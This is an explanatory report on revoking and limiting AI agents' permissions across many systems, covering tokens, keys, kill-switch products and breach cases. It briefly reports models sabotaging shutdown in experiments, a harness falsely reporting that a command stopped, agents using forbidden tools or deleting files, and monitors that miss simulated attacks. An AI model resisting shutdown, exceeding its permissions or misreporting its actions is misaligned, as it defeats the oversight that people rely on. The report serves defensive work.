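# Revoking and limiting AI agents across many systems without a master switch

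## How an agent's permissions come to be spread across systems

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act in other systems with little or no human approval of each step. A person gives it a goal, such as keeping an office stocked with laptops and paper, and the agent works out whether it needs to read an email, look up a record, pay an invoice or do something else. Many of those actions happen inside software that other companies run. The agent reaches that software through an integration, a connection that lets it read from or act in a system. For each integration it usually needs a credential, anything the system accepts as proof that the agent may act, such as a token, key or certificate. Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires.

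The model inside an agent cannot act on other systems by itself. To send an email, for example, it produces a structured request, and an ordinary program that holds the email credential carries the request out. Perez (2026) builds on this division in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, noting that revoking a credential or severing a connection stops the program whatever the model produces. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) turn the same point into a design rule that the model proposes an action and the system around it must decide whether to authorize it.

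In an invented example, a mid-sized firm runs a purchasing agent's program on its own server to buy supplies and computing capacity. The agent works through an email account, a customer database, a payment card, a cloud account, a ticketing system that runs scheduled jobs for it, and a research agent that looks up suppliers. A different company runs each of these six systems. The firm wants the agent to spend at most $5,000 a day in total. All the numbers in this example, including the token lifetimes below, are also invented.

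### One grant, step by step

The agent's access to email rests on OAuth, a standard for giving one application limited access to an account held with another company. Before OAuth, people gave applications their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused: applications stored the password, they gained far more access than they needed, and the user could not cut off one application without changing the password, which cut off all of them. OAuth improved on this by giving each application its own credential, and the scattering of an agent's permissions is partly a side effect.

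A successor is still in draft. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, describe a grant among four parties. In the example, the office manager is the "resource owner", who can grant access to the mailbox. The agent's program is the "client". The email provider runs both the "authorization server", which issues tokens, and the "resource server", which holds the mail. The grant then takes seven steps:

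1. The agent's program directs the office manager to the authorization server with a request for access, including a scope (the range of actions it wants, such as reading and sending mail).
2. The office manager signs in there and consents. The agent never receives the password.
3. The authorization server sends the program a temporary code that represents this consent.
4. The program identifies itself to the authorization server and presents the code.
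5. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token, valid here for 60 minutes. It also issues a refresh token, which the standard leaves optional.
6. The program attaches the access token to a request to the mail server.
7. The mail server checks the token and, if it is valid, does what the request asks.

Steps six and seven repeat until the hour is up. The mail server then returns an error, and the program presents the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. The office manager does not need to be involved. The program never sends the refresh token to the mail server, and the issuer chooses how long the token lasts. Hardt and colleagues mention, as one possibility, a refresh token that stays valid as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that rule, an agent that reads its mail daily would keep its access until somebody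 revoked it.

The mail server can perform the check in step seven in two ways. It can query the authorization server about the token, which is called introspection. Or the access token can be a signed block of data that contains the scope and expiry time, and the mail server can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. The second method is quick and saves the receiving systems considerable work. As Hardt and colleagues explain, OAuth evaluates the access policy only when the authorization server creates a new token, so the receiving systems need not keep synchronized copies of the policy.

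This saving can delay stopping the agent. If the office manager withdraws consent ten minutes after the last token was issued, a mail server that checks only signatures cannot detect the withdrawal, and the token can keep working until it expires. The exposure window is the time between the decision to stop an agent and the last moment it can act, and here it depends largely on the token's lifetime. Withdrawing the refresh token prevents the next renewal but may not disable the access token the agent already holds.

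Consent also specifies little about the task. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "email.send" contains no recipient, purpose or limit on content. The token therefore lets the agent write to anyone, even though the office manager meant it to write to suppliers.

### Keys, roles and borrowed permission

The customer database also uses OAuth, but its owner issued a refresh token with no expiry date. The payment card's owner instead gave the firm a static API key, a fixed secret string that the program sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use it, because the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief or a hijacked copy of the program. Surapani and colleagues describe revocation of such keys as manual and irregular. The key has no hourly renewal that someone could refuse, so it works until someone cancels it. Any other software that uses the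 same key then fails as well.

In the cloud account, the agent takes on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receives temporary credentials for one session. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a role session lasts one hour by default, and the customer can raise that to 12 hours. The firm in the example chose 12 hours, compared with 60 minutes for the email token. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, AWS evaluates the permissions behind a temporary credential at every request. An administrator can therefore block the agent's requests before the credential expires by removing those permissions, though the change may take a few minutes to take effect. This means a 12-hour credential whose permissions are checked at every request can be quicker to stop than a one-hour token that the receiving system checks by signature alone.

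AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, however, warns that revoking a role's current sessions denies access to everyone using that role, and that people may lose unsaved work. If the firm's accountants share the agent's role, they will lose access too.

The purchasing agent has set up a repeat order in the ticketing system, which places the order on schedule even if the agent's program isn't running. The purchasing agent also delegates some of its own permission to the research agent, which another company operates. The firm largely can't see what that company stores or for how long.

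| System, each with its own owner | What the permission consists of | What happens if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 60-minute access token plus refresh token | The program keeps renewing the access token |
| Customer database | Refresh token with no expiry | Access continues indefinitely |
| Payment card | Static API key | Access continues indefinitely |
| Cloud account | 12-hour role session | The session ends, though the program may be able to open another |
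| Ticketing system | Scheduled jobs | The jobs keep running |
| Research agent | Permission passed on by the purchasing agent | Depends on the company that operates it |

None of these permissions implies another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an assistant that retrieves records, has another agent review a draft, and sends out the result. Each boundary the work crosses requires its own authorization decision, because permission to access a document need not include permission to send it. Similarly, the purchasing agent's right to read a customer's order history does not include the right to buy what the customer wants. This separation limits what the agent can do by mistake, but it also means that revoking its right to read the history leaves its right to buy in place.

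### Four meanings of "stop"

Someone at the firm who says "stop the agent" could mean at least four things, and they fail in different ways.

Stopping the process means ending the program on the firm's server. That copy then sends no new requests, but Perez notes that someone can start the program again elsewhere. Even the local stop can be incomplete. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports tests of a harness, the program that runs a model and carries out its requests. In all three trials, testers interrupted the harness during a 30-second command. It immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. Three trials of one harness in one mode are weak evidence of how common the fault is, but they show that a report of stopping can be false on a single machine, before any outside company is involved.

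Cutting off the model means that its provider stops answering the program's requests. The agent can no longer choose new actions, but the program still runs and, as Perez observes, may carry out instructions the model has already issued. A program that can switch to a second provider's model would continue with little interruption. Every credential in the table also remains valid.

Revoking credentials reaches further because it works in the systems where the agent acts. However, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that revocation only makes one named token unacceptable under its issuer's rules. Other credentials derived from that token may survive, as may stored copies of an earlier decision to allow access and work that a system has already accepted. Their central example is close to the firm's position. A task places a message in a queue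 and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation of cancellation, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit. Although all three observations are correct, a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a completed transaction.

Preventing effects means stopping any further change an action would make in the world, such as a payment, email or deletion, even if the action is already queued. The system that would make the change has to refuse at the moment of making it. Zhu and Wang compared the approaches in a small test suite. In two runs the controller only cancelled the task, and in one it only retired the permission centrally. An already scheduled action went through in all three. In two further runs the controller retired the permission and also installed a barrier at the receiving end, which rejected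 the late action. The tests involved no real outside providers, so they establish the logic of the distinction but not how any vendor's product behaves. Even a perfect barrier cannot undo earlier effects. A sent email stays sent, and reversing a payment takes a new transaction.

Telling the model to stop is much weaker than any of these measures. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models of the GPT-5 and Grok 4 generation sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, and Perez warns that they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The results are still reason enough to put the controls where the agent cannot alter them.

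### Why nobody holds the master switch

A global kill switch would be one control that stopped an agent from acting anywhere. Some laws use similar language. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Perez objects that such provisions are written as if the system could be halted at a single place. An agent has at least six such places, from the model and its connections to outside tools down to the processors and the power supply. The developer, the firm using the agent and the operators of the infrastructure can each stop only part of the system.

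The firm has only partial brakes, which are controls that stop some of the agent's actions in some systems and leave the rest unaffected. Cancelling the card key and withdrawing consent for the mailbox are both partial brakes. A threshold control blocks or pauses the agent when it reaches a limit on the amount, rate or number of its actions. The firm intends the $5,000 daily maximum to work this way, but nothing enforces it yet. The card company can enforce a limit on card payments and the cloud provider may offer one on computing, but neither counts what the agent spends through the other.

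The nearest thing to a master switch would be the firm's identity provider, the service that records who or what an account is and issues tokens for it. This can work well inside one organization. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, finds that existing OAuth methods are adequate for agents that stay within a single trust domain but may fall short when agents cross into others. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, defines a trust domain as the boundary that a single identity provider manages. If all six systems accepted only the firm's own tokens and checked each token with the firm before acting, disabling one account would stop nearly all of the agent's later actions.

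Six different owners control the purchasing agent's permissions, and each can act only on its own part. The email provider can refuse to renew a token but has no control over the card key, and the card company can cancel that key but cannot end the cloud session. The company behind the research agent decides for itself what happens to the permission it received. The firm can ask all six owners to act, but it has to follow six different procedures and wait for each to take effect. If an employee shuts down the firm's own server, the agent's program ends, but the ticketing system still places tomorrow's repeat order on schedule.

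## Finding every permission, and what outsiders cannot inspect

Nobody at the firm can cancel the repeat order without knowing that it exists. The first practical task is therefore to list the agent's permissions, where each one is recorded, and who can read the record. The firm should make this list before anything goes wrong, because some records lag by days and others disappear after a few months.

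Many companies have no such list. TechInformed reports that 82% of enterprises in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, published in April 2026, had unknown AI agents in their systems. Token Security, a security vendor, commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a classification of the risks that machine accounts pose, suggests how this happens. Business units and developers set up agents outside any formal process, and some agents keep their access after their project ends. Routine access reviews miss them because those reviews rely on managers and employees to confirm that a person still needs access.

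### Seven places to look

The search starts at the identity provider, where one administrator can see many grants at once. In the example, the email provider is also the firm's identity provider, as Google is for many companies that use Workspace. Google gives administrators a list of "accessed apps", with the number of users of each app and the kinds of data it has requested. Viewing the list requires a specific administrator privilege, so the office manager who approved the agent probably can't see it. Details typically appear 24 to 48 hours after someone authorizes an app, so a grant made this morning may be missing. The list also omits the scopes of Google's own apps.

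An administrator who suspects a particular app can search for it directly. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) explains how in three common identity providers. In Google Workspace, the administrator searches the log for every user who authorized the app, then checks whether each still has an active token. In Microsoft's Entra ID, the app may appear among the "enterprise applications", and in Okta among the applications, with a list of assigned users. The Google search covers only the period kept in the log, which is six months by default on many subscription plans, according to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026). It may therefore miss an app that someone authorized last year, even if the app's token still works.

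The next grants to find are those that only the vendors record. The customer database issued its own refresh token to the agent, so the record is in the database vendor's list of connected applications, which the firm's database administrator can read. The identity provider may show that an employee signs in to the database, but it has no record of that token. To find such vendors, the firm can start with the systems listed in the agent's configuration, which its developers can read. Invoices also help, though they leave out free accounts.

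The provider keeps a record of each static key, but there are also copies elsewhere. The card company's website lists the keys it has issued, and whoever manages the card account can read that list, though it may not show which program uses a key. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends one key per agent, so that a company can trace a run of unexpected charges to the agent responsible. The copies are often in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. Trend Micro estimates that a single project on the hosting platform Vercel commonly has 10 to 30 of these, which would mean 500 to 1,500 credentials for a company with 50 projects. The total is probably somewhat high, since not every variable holds a credential. The firm's server administrator can search its machines and code for copies of the card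 key, but can't prove that nobody copied it somewhere else.

A cloud administrator can read both what a cloud role permits and who may take it on. The second is easier to overlook, because a cloud account can be set to trust another company's identity system. Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight gives IT Brew the example of an agent that runs in Entra and reaches Google Cloud through a setting on Google's side. Someone has to remove that setting separately when the agent is retired.

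Scheduled jobs and webhooks are not credentials, so a list of tokens won't include them. A webhook is a standing instruction for one system to send a message to another whenever an event occurs. The sending system keeps the record, which its administrators can usually read, just as the ticketing system keeps the schedule for the repeat order. Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix advises in IT Brew's article that companies audit an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it, including what activates it and which other agents it deals with. That would catch a daily order but could easily miss a quarterly one, so the firm needs to read the schedule as well as the activity log.

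Permissions passed to other agents are harder to trace. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may create sub-agents or follow long chains of delegation that their operators can't always see. The guidance would prohibit agents from starting unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The firm's developers can read what the purchasing agent sent to the research agent if they logged it, but only the company that runs the research agent can read what happened to the permission afterwards.

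The firm also has to check software it has already bought, since vendors increasingly build agents into it. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, offers agents that can start automatically when data changes. If the vendor provides a record, the product's administrator can read it in the settings. Employees may also run agents on their own laptops. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which evaluates ways to find these agents, points out that an ordinary software inventory misses any agent without an installer and doesn't show whether anyone uses an installed one. Microsoft's Defender security software identifies a local agent when it detects the agent's running process, so the firm would have to keep checking.

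A finished list also goes out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key not in the registry. The firm can refuse access in systems it controls, but elsewhere it can do so only where the vendor's settings allow.

### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

A breach in April 2026 showed how much can depend on one entry in such an inventory. In June 2025, Context.ai, a small AI company, had released AI Office Suite, which let users have agents act in their other applications. According to *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai's own statement, at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a list of Vercel's suppliers would probably have omitted Context.ai. Vercel's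 Google settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions for the company account. By default, Google lets users sign in to any third-party app, which can then request their data from Google services that the administrator has not restricted.

In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. In April, after receiving information from Vercel and investigating further, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the environment could not disable any tokens already copied, because Google's systems decide whether to accept them.

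According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to reach the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker entered Vercel's internal systems and decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", which could include API keys, database passwords and signing keys. Trend Micro notes that new variables were non-sensitive by default. One employee's permission for an AI product had therefore exposed Vercel customers' credentials for other systems.

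Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers, then found a small number of additional accounts after searching its logs more widely. It also found a few accounts with signs of compromise that appeared unrelated to the incident and did not seem to have started on Vercel's systems. The bulletin gives no totals. Vercel told customers to replace exposed credentials before deleting a project or account, because the stolen keys would still work elsewhere after deletion. It also published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app so that other companies could search for it, and warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organizations. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026, about six months after disclosing it.

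Trend Micro lists as confirmed that the incident began when malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer, but Wiz calls this unconfirmed and Context.ai's statement doesn't mention it. One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI warned them on April 10, nine days before the disclosure, about a leaked key supposedly stored only at Vercel. If the report is accurate, at least one key had already leaked by then, though this doesn't establish when Vercel knew.

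The first step of the inventory could have revealed this grant, since Google's list of accessed apps is meant to record such authorizations. An administrator could then have blocked the app. But no list at Vercel could have shown how well Context.ai protected the token. Wiz compares the case to the earlier theft of tokens from Salesloft Drift, another trusted integration.

### Why a vendor's constraints are hard to inspect

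Even a complete inventory mostly describes what an agent is allowed to do. The firm also needs to know what would limit the agent, and many of those limits operate inside other companies' systems.

Some vendors don't publish all their limits. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* gives several figures, including a general maximum of 80 content-creating requests per minute and 500 per hour. But it warns that these secondary limits can change without notice and that users may meet one "for undisclosed reasons". LinkedIn publishes no standard limits. Its developers can look them up in a portal, but LinkedIn's *Rate Limiting* explains that the portal shows only the functions an application has already called that day, so developers have to make a test call to find the limit on any other function. In rare cases LinkedIn also uses its rate-limit error code to protect its infrastructure, so a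 refusal doesn't always mean that the application reached its limit. The purchasing firm should not rely on a vendor's rate limit to restrain an agent unless the vendor has committed to keeping that limit.

To save time, a system may also store its decision to allow an agent's action and reuse it later. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions were checked broadly at startup. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent keeps relying on the old approvals for account changes that should need a fresh check each time. A customer looking at the settings page would see the current permission but couldn't tell whether the vendor's servers were still using an earlier one.

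Broad scopes also hide the rules that matter in practice. The mailbox grant allows the agent to send email, but it doesn't show that the provider may separately block bulk messages or suspicious recipients. Even a rule that appears in an agent's settings, such as "Never spend more than $500 on one order", could be a hard limit in one product and little more than a request in another. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of how users control agents, includes systems with no known enforcement mechanism, where the agent is just expected to comply. In others, a second AI model judges whether an action is allowed, and its judgment can vary.

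The firm could use logs to answer some of these questions, but logs are often incomplete. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that the tools an agent uses may operate outside the monitored system. Vendors may keep logs for different lengths of time depending on the customer's subscription, and may charge extra for more detailed records. A contract may also forbid security tests or heavy automated traffic, so the firm would need written permission before testing a limit itself.

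### Reading, testing and taking the vendor's word

The firm can therefore establish some facts by reading records, such as which apps have a grant, which scopes they received and which jobs are scheduled. It can establish others only by testing. With permission, it could revoke a spare email token and send harmless requests until one fails, to measure how long the token kept working after it was revoked. *How Agents Ask for Permission* used a related approach on five commercial agents from two companies, including Claude, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The researchers walked through each product as a user would, examining how people set permissions and how reliably the product applied them. Such tests reveal behavior that documentation may omit, but a result can become obsolete when the vendor changes its software.

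The firm can't verify from outside whether the research agent's company deleted a token, kept a backup or passed the permission on. It can ask for a written commitment, but a vendor can be honestly mistaken. In March, Context.ai believed it had identified and stopped the intrusion into its systems, but it did not yet know about the stolen tokens.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) provides the best evidence on how much vendors disclose. It covers 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. These 30 agents were chosen from 95 candidates found through AI-assisted searches. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things through outside tools and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming expertise and reasonably prominent, for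 example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, for a total of 1,350 entries. Each person handled particular fields across all the agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They used documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, and created accounts to look at the products where they could. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded at all, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

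Disclosure was weakest on safety. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Business platforms had the largest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no disclosed internal safety results, and 23 had no information about outside testing. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from its underlying model, for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

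Documented ways to stop an agent were more common. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop mechanism for 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents had no documented stop option even though they could run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. These controls pause or abort an agent's work, but a buyer who reads about one still doesn't know whether the agent's tokens would remain valid.

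The Index did not test any of those buttons either. It relied on public information and ran no experiments, so a documented control might fail and an undocumented one might work. It searched only English and Mandarin material, excluded specialized and internal agents, and described products as of December 31, 2025. Several have surely changed since. The Index is good evidence of what a prospective customer could learn without privileged access, but much weaker evidence of how safe any particular agent is.

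### The purchasing agent's inventory

The firm's first inventory might look like the table below. "Test" marks an unknown that the firm could investigate from outside if its contract allows, and "ask" marks one that it needs the vendor to resolve.

| Permission | Where the record is | Who can read it | What it allows | Vendor's own limits | How long it works after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
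| Email tokens | Email provider's admin console | Firm's email administrator | Reading and sending mail, to anyone | Unknown: test | Up to 60 minutes if the server checks only signatures; actual time unknown: test |
| Customer database token | Database vendor's list of connected apps | Firm's database administrator | Reading order histories | Unknown: test | Unknown: test |
| Payment card key | Card company's key list; copies on the firm's server | Card account manager; server administrator | Making payments | Unknown: ask | Unknown: test |
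| Cloud role | Cloud account's permission settings | Firm's cloud administrator | Buying computing capacity | Unknown: ask | A few minutes, according to the provider |
| Repeat order | Ticketing system's schedule | Ticketing administrator | Placing the same order regularly | Unknown: ask | Unknown for an order already in the queue: test |
| Permission passed to the research agent | Firm's log of what it sent; the other company's records | Firm's developers; the other company | Looking up suppliers; further uses unknown: ask | Unknown: ask | Unknown: ask |
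| Agents built into the six products | Each product's settings, if the vendor lists them | Each product's administrator | Unknown: ask | Unknown: ask | Unknown: ask |

The card key deserves attention first because it can spend money directly and has no expiry date. The firm could ask the card company today whether it can limit each payment and how quickly a cancelled key stops working. The research agent's row will take longer to fill in, because the firm may have to negotiate for answers the other company isn't yet obliged to give.

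## Choosing between partial brakes and a global stop

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 400 monitors instead of 40. The office manager could cancel that order, take away the agent's payment card, or cut off everything the agent can reach. If the manager only cancels the order, the agent can repeat the mistake. Cutting off everything also stops the paper delivery and the computing jobs that were going well. How much to stop depends on what went wrong and which controls exist.

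### Seven levels of stopping

| Level | Who holds the control | What it halts | What survives | Healthy work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | The firm, if requests pass through a checkpoint it runs; otherwise the receiving system's owner | One action, such as the monitor order | The agent, which can try again | Almost none |
| One session | The firm, or the vendor that hosts the session | The remaining steps of one task or conversation | Other sessions, new sessions, and jobs already handed to another system | The rest of that task |
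| One tool | The owner of the system behind the tool, or the firm on its own server | Every use of that tool, such as card payments | All other access, including other ways to spend, such as the cloud account | All purchases by card, and any other program that shares the key |
| One agent | The firm | New actions by that agent, as far as the control reaches | Often tokens already issued, scheduled orders, and permission passed to the research agent | Everything the agent does |
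| Customer account | Each vendor, usually through an administrator at the firm | The firm's integrations at that vendor | Accounts with other vendors, and any type of credential the control omits | Colleagues' and other agents' work at that vendor |
| Network access | The firm | Traffic between the agent's machine and other systems | Jobs and agents on other companies' machines | Everything else on the machine, if the block covers all of it |
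| Model access | The model provider, though the firm can cancel its own subscription | New decisions by that model | Every credential and scheduled job, and the agent itself if it can use another model | Every product that relies on the model, if the provider withdraws it entirely |

A wider stop does not always include the narrower ones. When a provider withdraws a model, all customers lose access to it, but the purchasing agent's card key still works. Cancelling that key blocks the card payments and affects only this firm.

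Stopping a whole model can interrupt agents that are working properly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive after the government concluded, as Representative Ted Lieu recounts, that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. The directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for all customers until July 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A business that depended on one of them could have lost a well-behaved agent for almost three weeks.

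Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, an analysis for technology managers, recommends that companies prepare for such interruptions by putting their own proxy, a relay program, between the agent and the model. A company could then switch to another provider or to a model on its own servers. This lets agents that are working properly continue, but the company then needs its own way to block every model the agent can use.

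### Products sold as kill switches

Several companies now sell a "kill switch" for agents, and each product covers only some of these levels.

In Okta, an identity provider, stopping an individual agent starts with three separate manual steps. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but any token it already holds keeps working until it expires or the administrator revokes it, so a complete stop needs at least a fourth step. The third step may also interrupt healthy work, because other programs that use the same authorization server can no longer get new tokens from it.

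As of June 2026, Okta's switch had no automatic triggers. Okta planned to add them, so a buyer should check whether a later version has them. In the meantime, Okta advised customers who wanted a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff. The switch also does not appear to control credentials that Okta did not issue. If the purchasing firm used Okta, the card company would still accept the card key after all four steps.

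MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells software for connecting other software. Its Agent Kill Switch lets an operator stop a single request, a session, one running copy of an agent, or an entire tenant, meaning everything in one customer's account. The switch works at MuleSoft's own proxies, which stop passing a quarantined agent's traffic to any model. Neighboring agents also refuse its requests. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the product as blocking the credentials an agent needs, but MuleSoft's own account describes blocked traffic and does not mention revoking tokens at outside companies. If the product only blocks traffic, a stolen copy of the agent's email token would still work from a machine outside MuleSoft's network.

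MuleSoft also advertises a "Restore" command that returns an agent to its exact earlier state, so that a false alarm interrupts work for only a few seconds. Staff would be less hesitant to stop an agent on a suspicion if they could restart it this easily. But the command can restore only what MuleSoft controls. If the purchasing agent was waiting for a supplier's quote when it stopped, the quote may have lapsed by the time it starts again. MuleSoft sensibly recommends trying both a stop and a restore on an agent that isn't doing real work.

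CrowdStrike, a security company, launched its AI Kill Switch on November 3, 2026. An administrator can stop an agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines, and cut its access to the company network. A copy on any other machine could still start. CrowdStrike's announcement promised to terminate an agent "at the root", where it runs, but at launch the switch acted at CrowdStrike's gateway, a checkpoint for the agent's requests. Termination on the laptop or server itself was due "soon". For the purchasing firm, cutting network access would stop requests from its own server to all six outside systems, but not the scheduled repeat order.

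The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* quotes George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, as saying of companies building agents that "they never had the off button, and now they do". This overstates what one product can do. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says that staff must notice the harm and work out which agent is causing it before they can stop it.

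Some evidence supports Parnes's point. Axios reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, the monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. The test accompanied Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced, and an order for 400 monitors is easier to notice than deliberate sabotage. Still, a firm should not assume that an automatic trigger will catch everything worth stopping.

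Other vendors cover levels that these products don't. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Straiker's product can withdraw an agent's access to particular tools and data, and Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold.

Buildkite, which sells a service for building and testing software, gives an unusually clear account of what its control omits. Its *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* explains that an administrator can revoke the organization's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens during a suspected security incident. Revocation runs in the background, so the administrator's click only starts it. Every affected integration, including the administrator's own, then stops until its user authorizes it again.

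The control leaves these credentials working:

- personal API access tokens
- "agent tokens", which belong to the programs that run Buildkite's build jobs and have nothing to do with AI
- browser sessions
- OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token
- access to other organizations

This control also doesn't affect authorizations granted after the administrator confirms the action. If an AI agent was using a personal API token, the control would interrupt colleagues' healthy integrations and leave the agent running. An administrator should therefore check the inventory to see what kind of credential the agent holds before choosing a control.

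### The dispute over a single emergency control

Two views in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* appear to conflict. R "Ray" Wang of Constellation Research argues that people should be able to turn off a technology, though he concedes it isn't easy. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. He wants companies to control their own agents and defend against everyone else's.

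Wang and Rebholz can both be right, because Wang states what people should be able to do, while Rebholz judges whether one switch could do it everywhere. A company can build something close to a single control if it owns a point that all of an agent's requests must pass through. The purchasing agent has no such point, because its repeat order and the research agent both run elsewhere.

Some proposals would put the common point of control in the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorization. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but the institute thinks they need better protection against tampering. The countries that have the chips would also need to coordinate. Such a switch could stop a dangerous model in many places at once, but it wouldn't stop the repeat order,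 because a ticketing system can place a scheduled order without an AI chip.

The security company Check Point questions whether stopping an agent is usually the right response, the Finnish technology site ETN reports. If an attacker has taken over an agent, Check Point says software should stop it immediately, because no person can react fast enough. But it considers it far more common for an agent to pursue its task too persistently and use a forbidden tool or delete files when it meets an obstacle. For these cases, Check Point prefers "agentic steering", in which software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and tries to offer the agent a safe alternative.

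In Check Point's laboratory experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the dangerous action, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. Check Point sells security products, and it did not test a commercial product in these experiments. It still argues persuasively that employees will look for ways around a control that often interrupts a software migration or a customer's request. For the monitor order, steering might mean refusing the purchase and having the agent ask the office manager to confirm the quantity.

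Steering depends on software that can recognize a dangerous action, so it works poorly when nobody understands what the agent is doing. OpenAI's revised procedure makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. According to Axios, an AI monitor alerts staff to suspicious behavior, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. An agent that can place an order every few seconds could place hundreds in that time. A purchasing firm could instead pause payments at once and give staff 30 minutes to approve a restart.

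The firm can settle much of this before an incident. If it understands the fault and has no reason to suspect an attacker, it can block the request or the tool and let other work continue. If it suspects that someone has hijacked the agent or copied its credentials, it should withdraw every permission, since the attacker may be able to use any of them. When it can't tell which, it should decide based on how much harm stopping would do. A day without new office supplies is a nuisance, so this firm should lean toward stopping too much. A hospital whose agent helps to fill prescriptions would need a safe fallback before it could do the same.

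Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert suggests in IT Brew that companies divide their agents into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity. The purchasing firm would then give its agent a separate role in the cloud account, and revoking that role would no longer lock out the accountants.

### How a partial fix worsened Knight Capital's losses

A 2012 incident at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, shows what can happen when a company tries to repair a running system before stopping it. The system was an automated order router with no AI model. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

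The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges and other trading venues. It ran on eight servers, which still contained an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. It was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could not detect that it had already filled the flagged orders.

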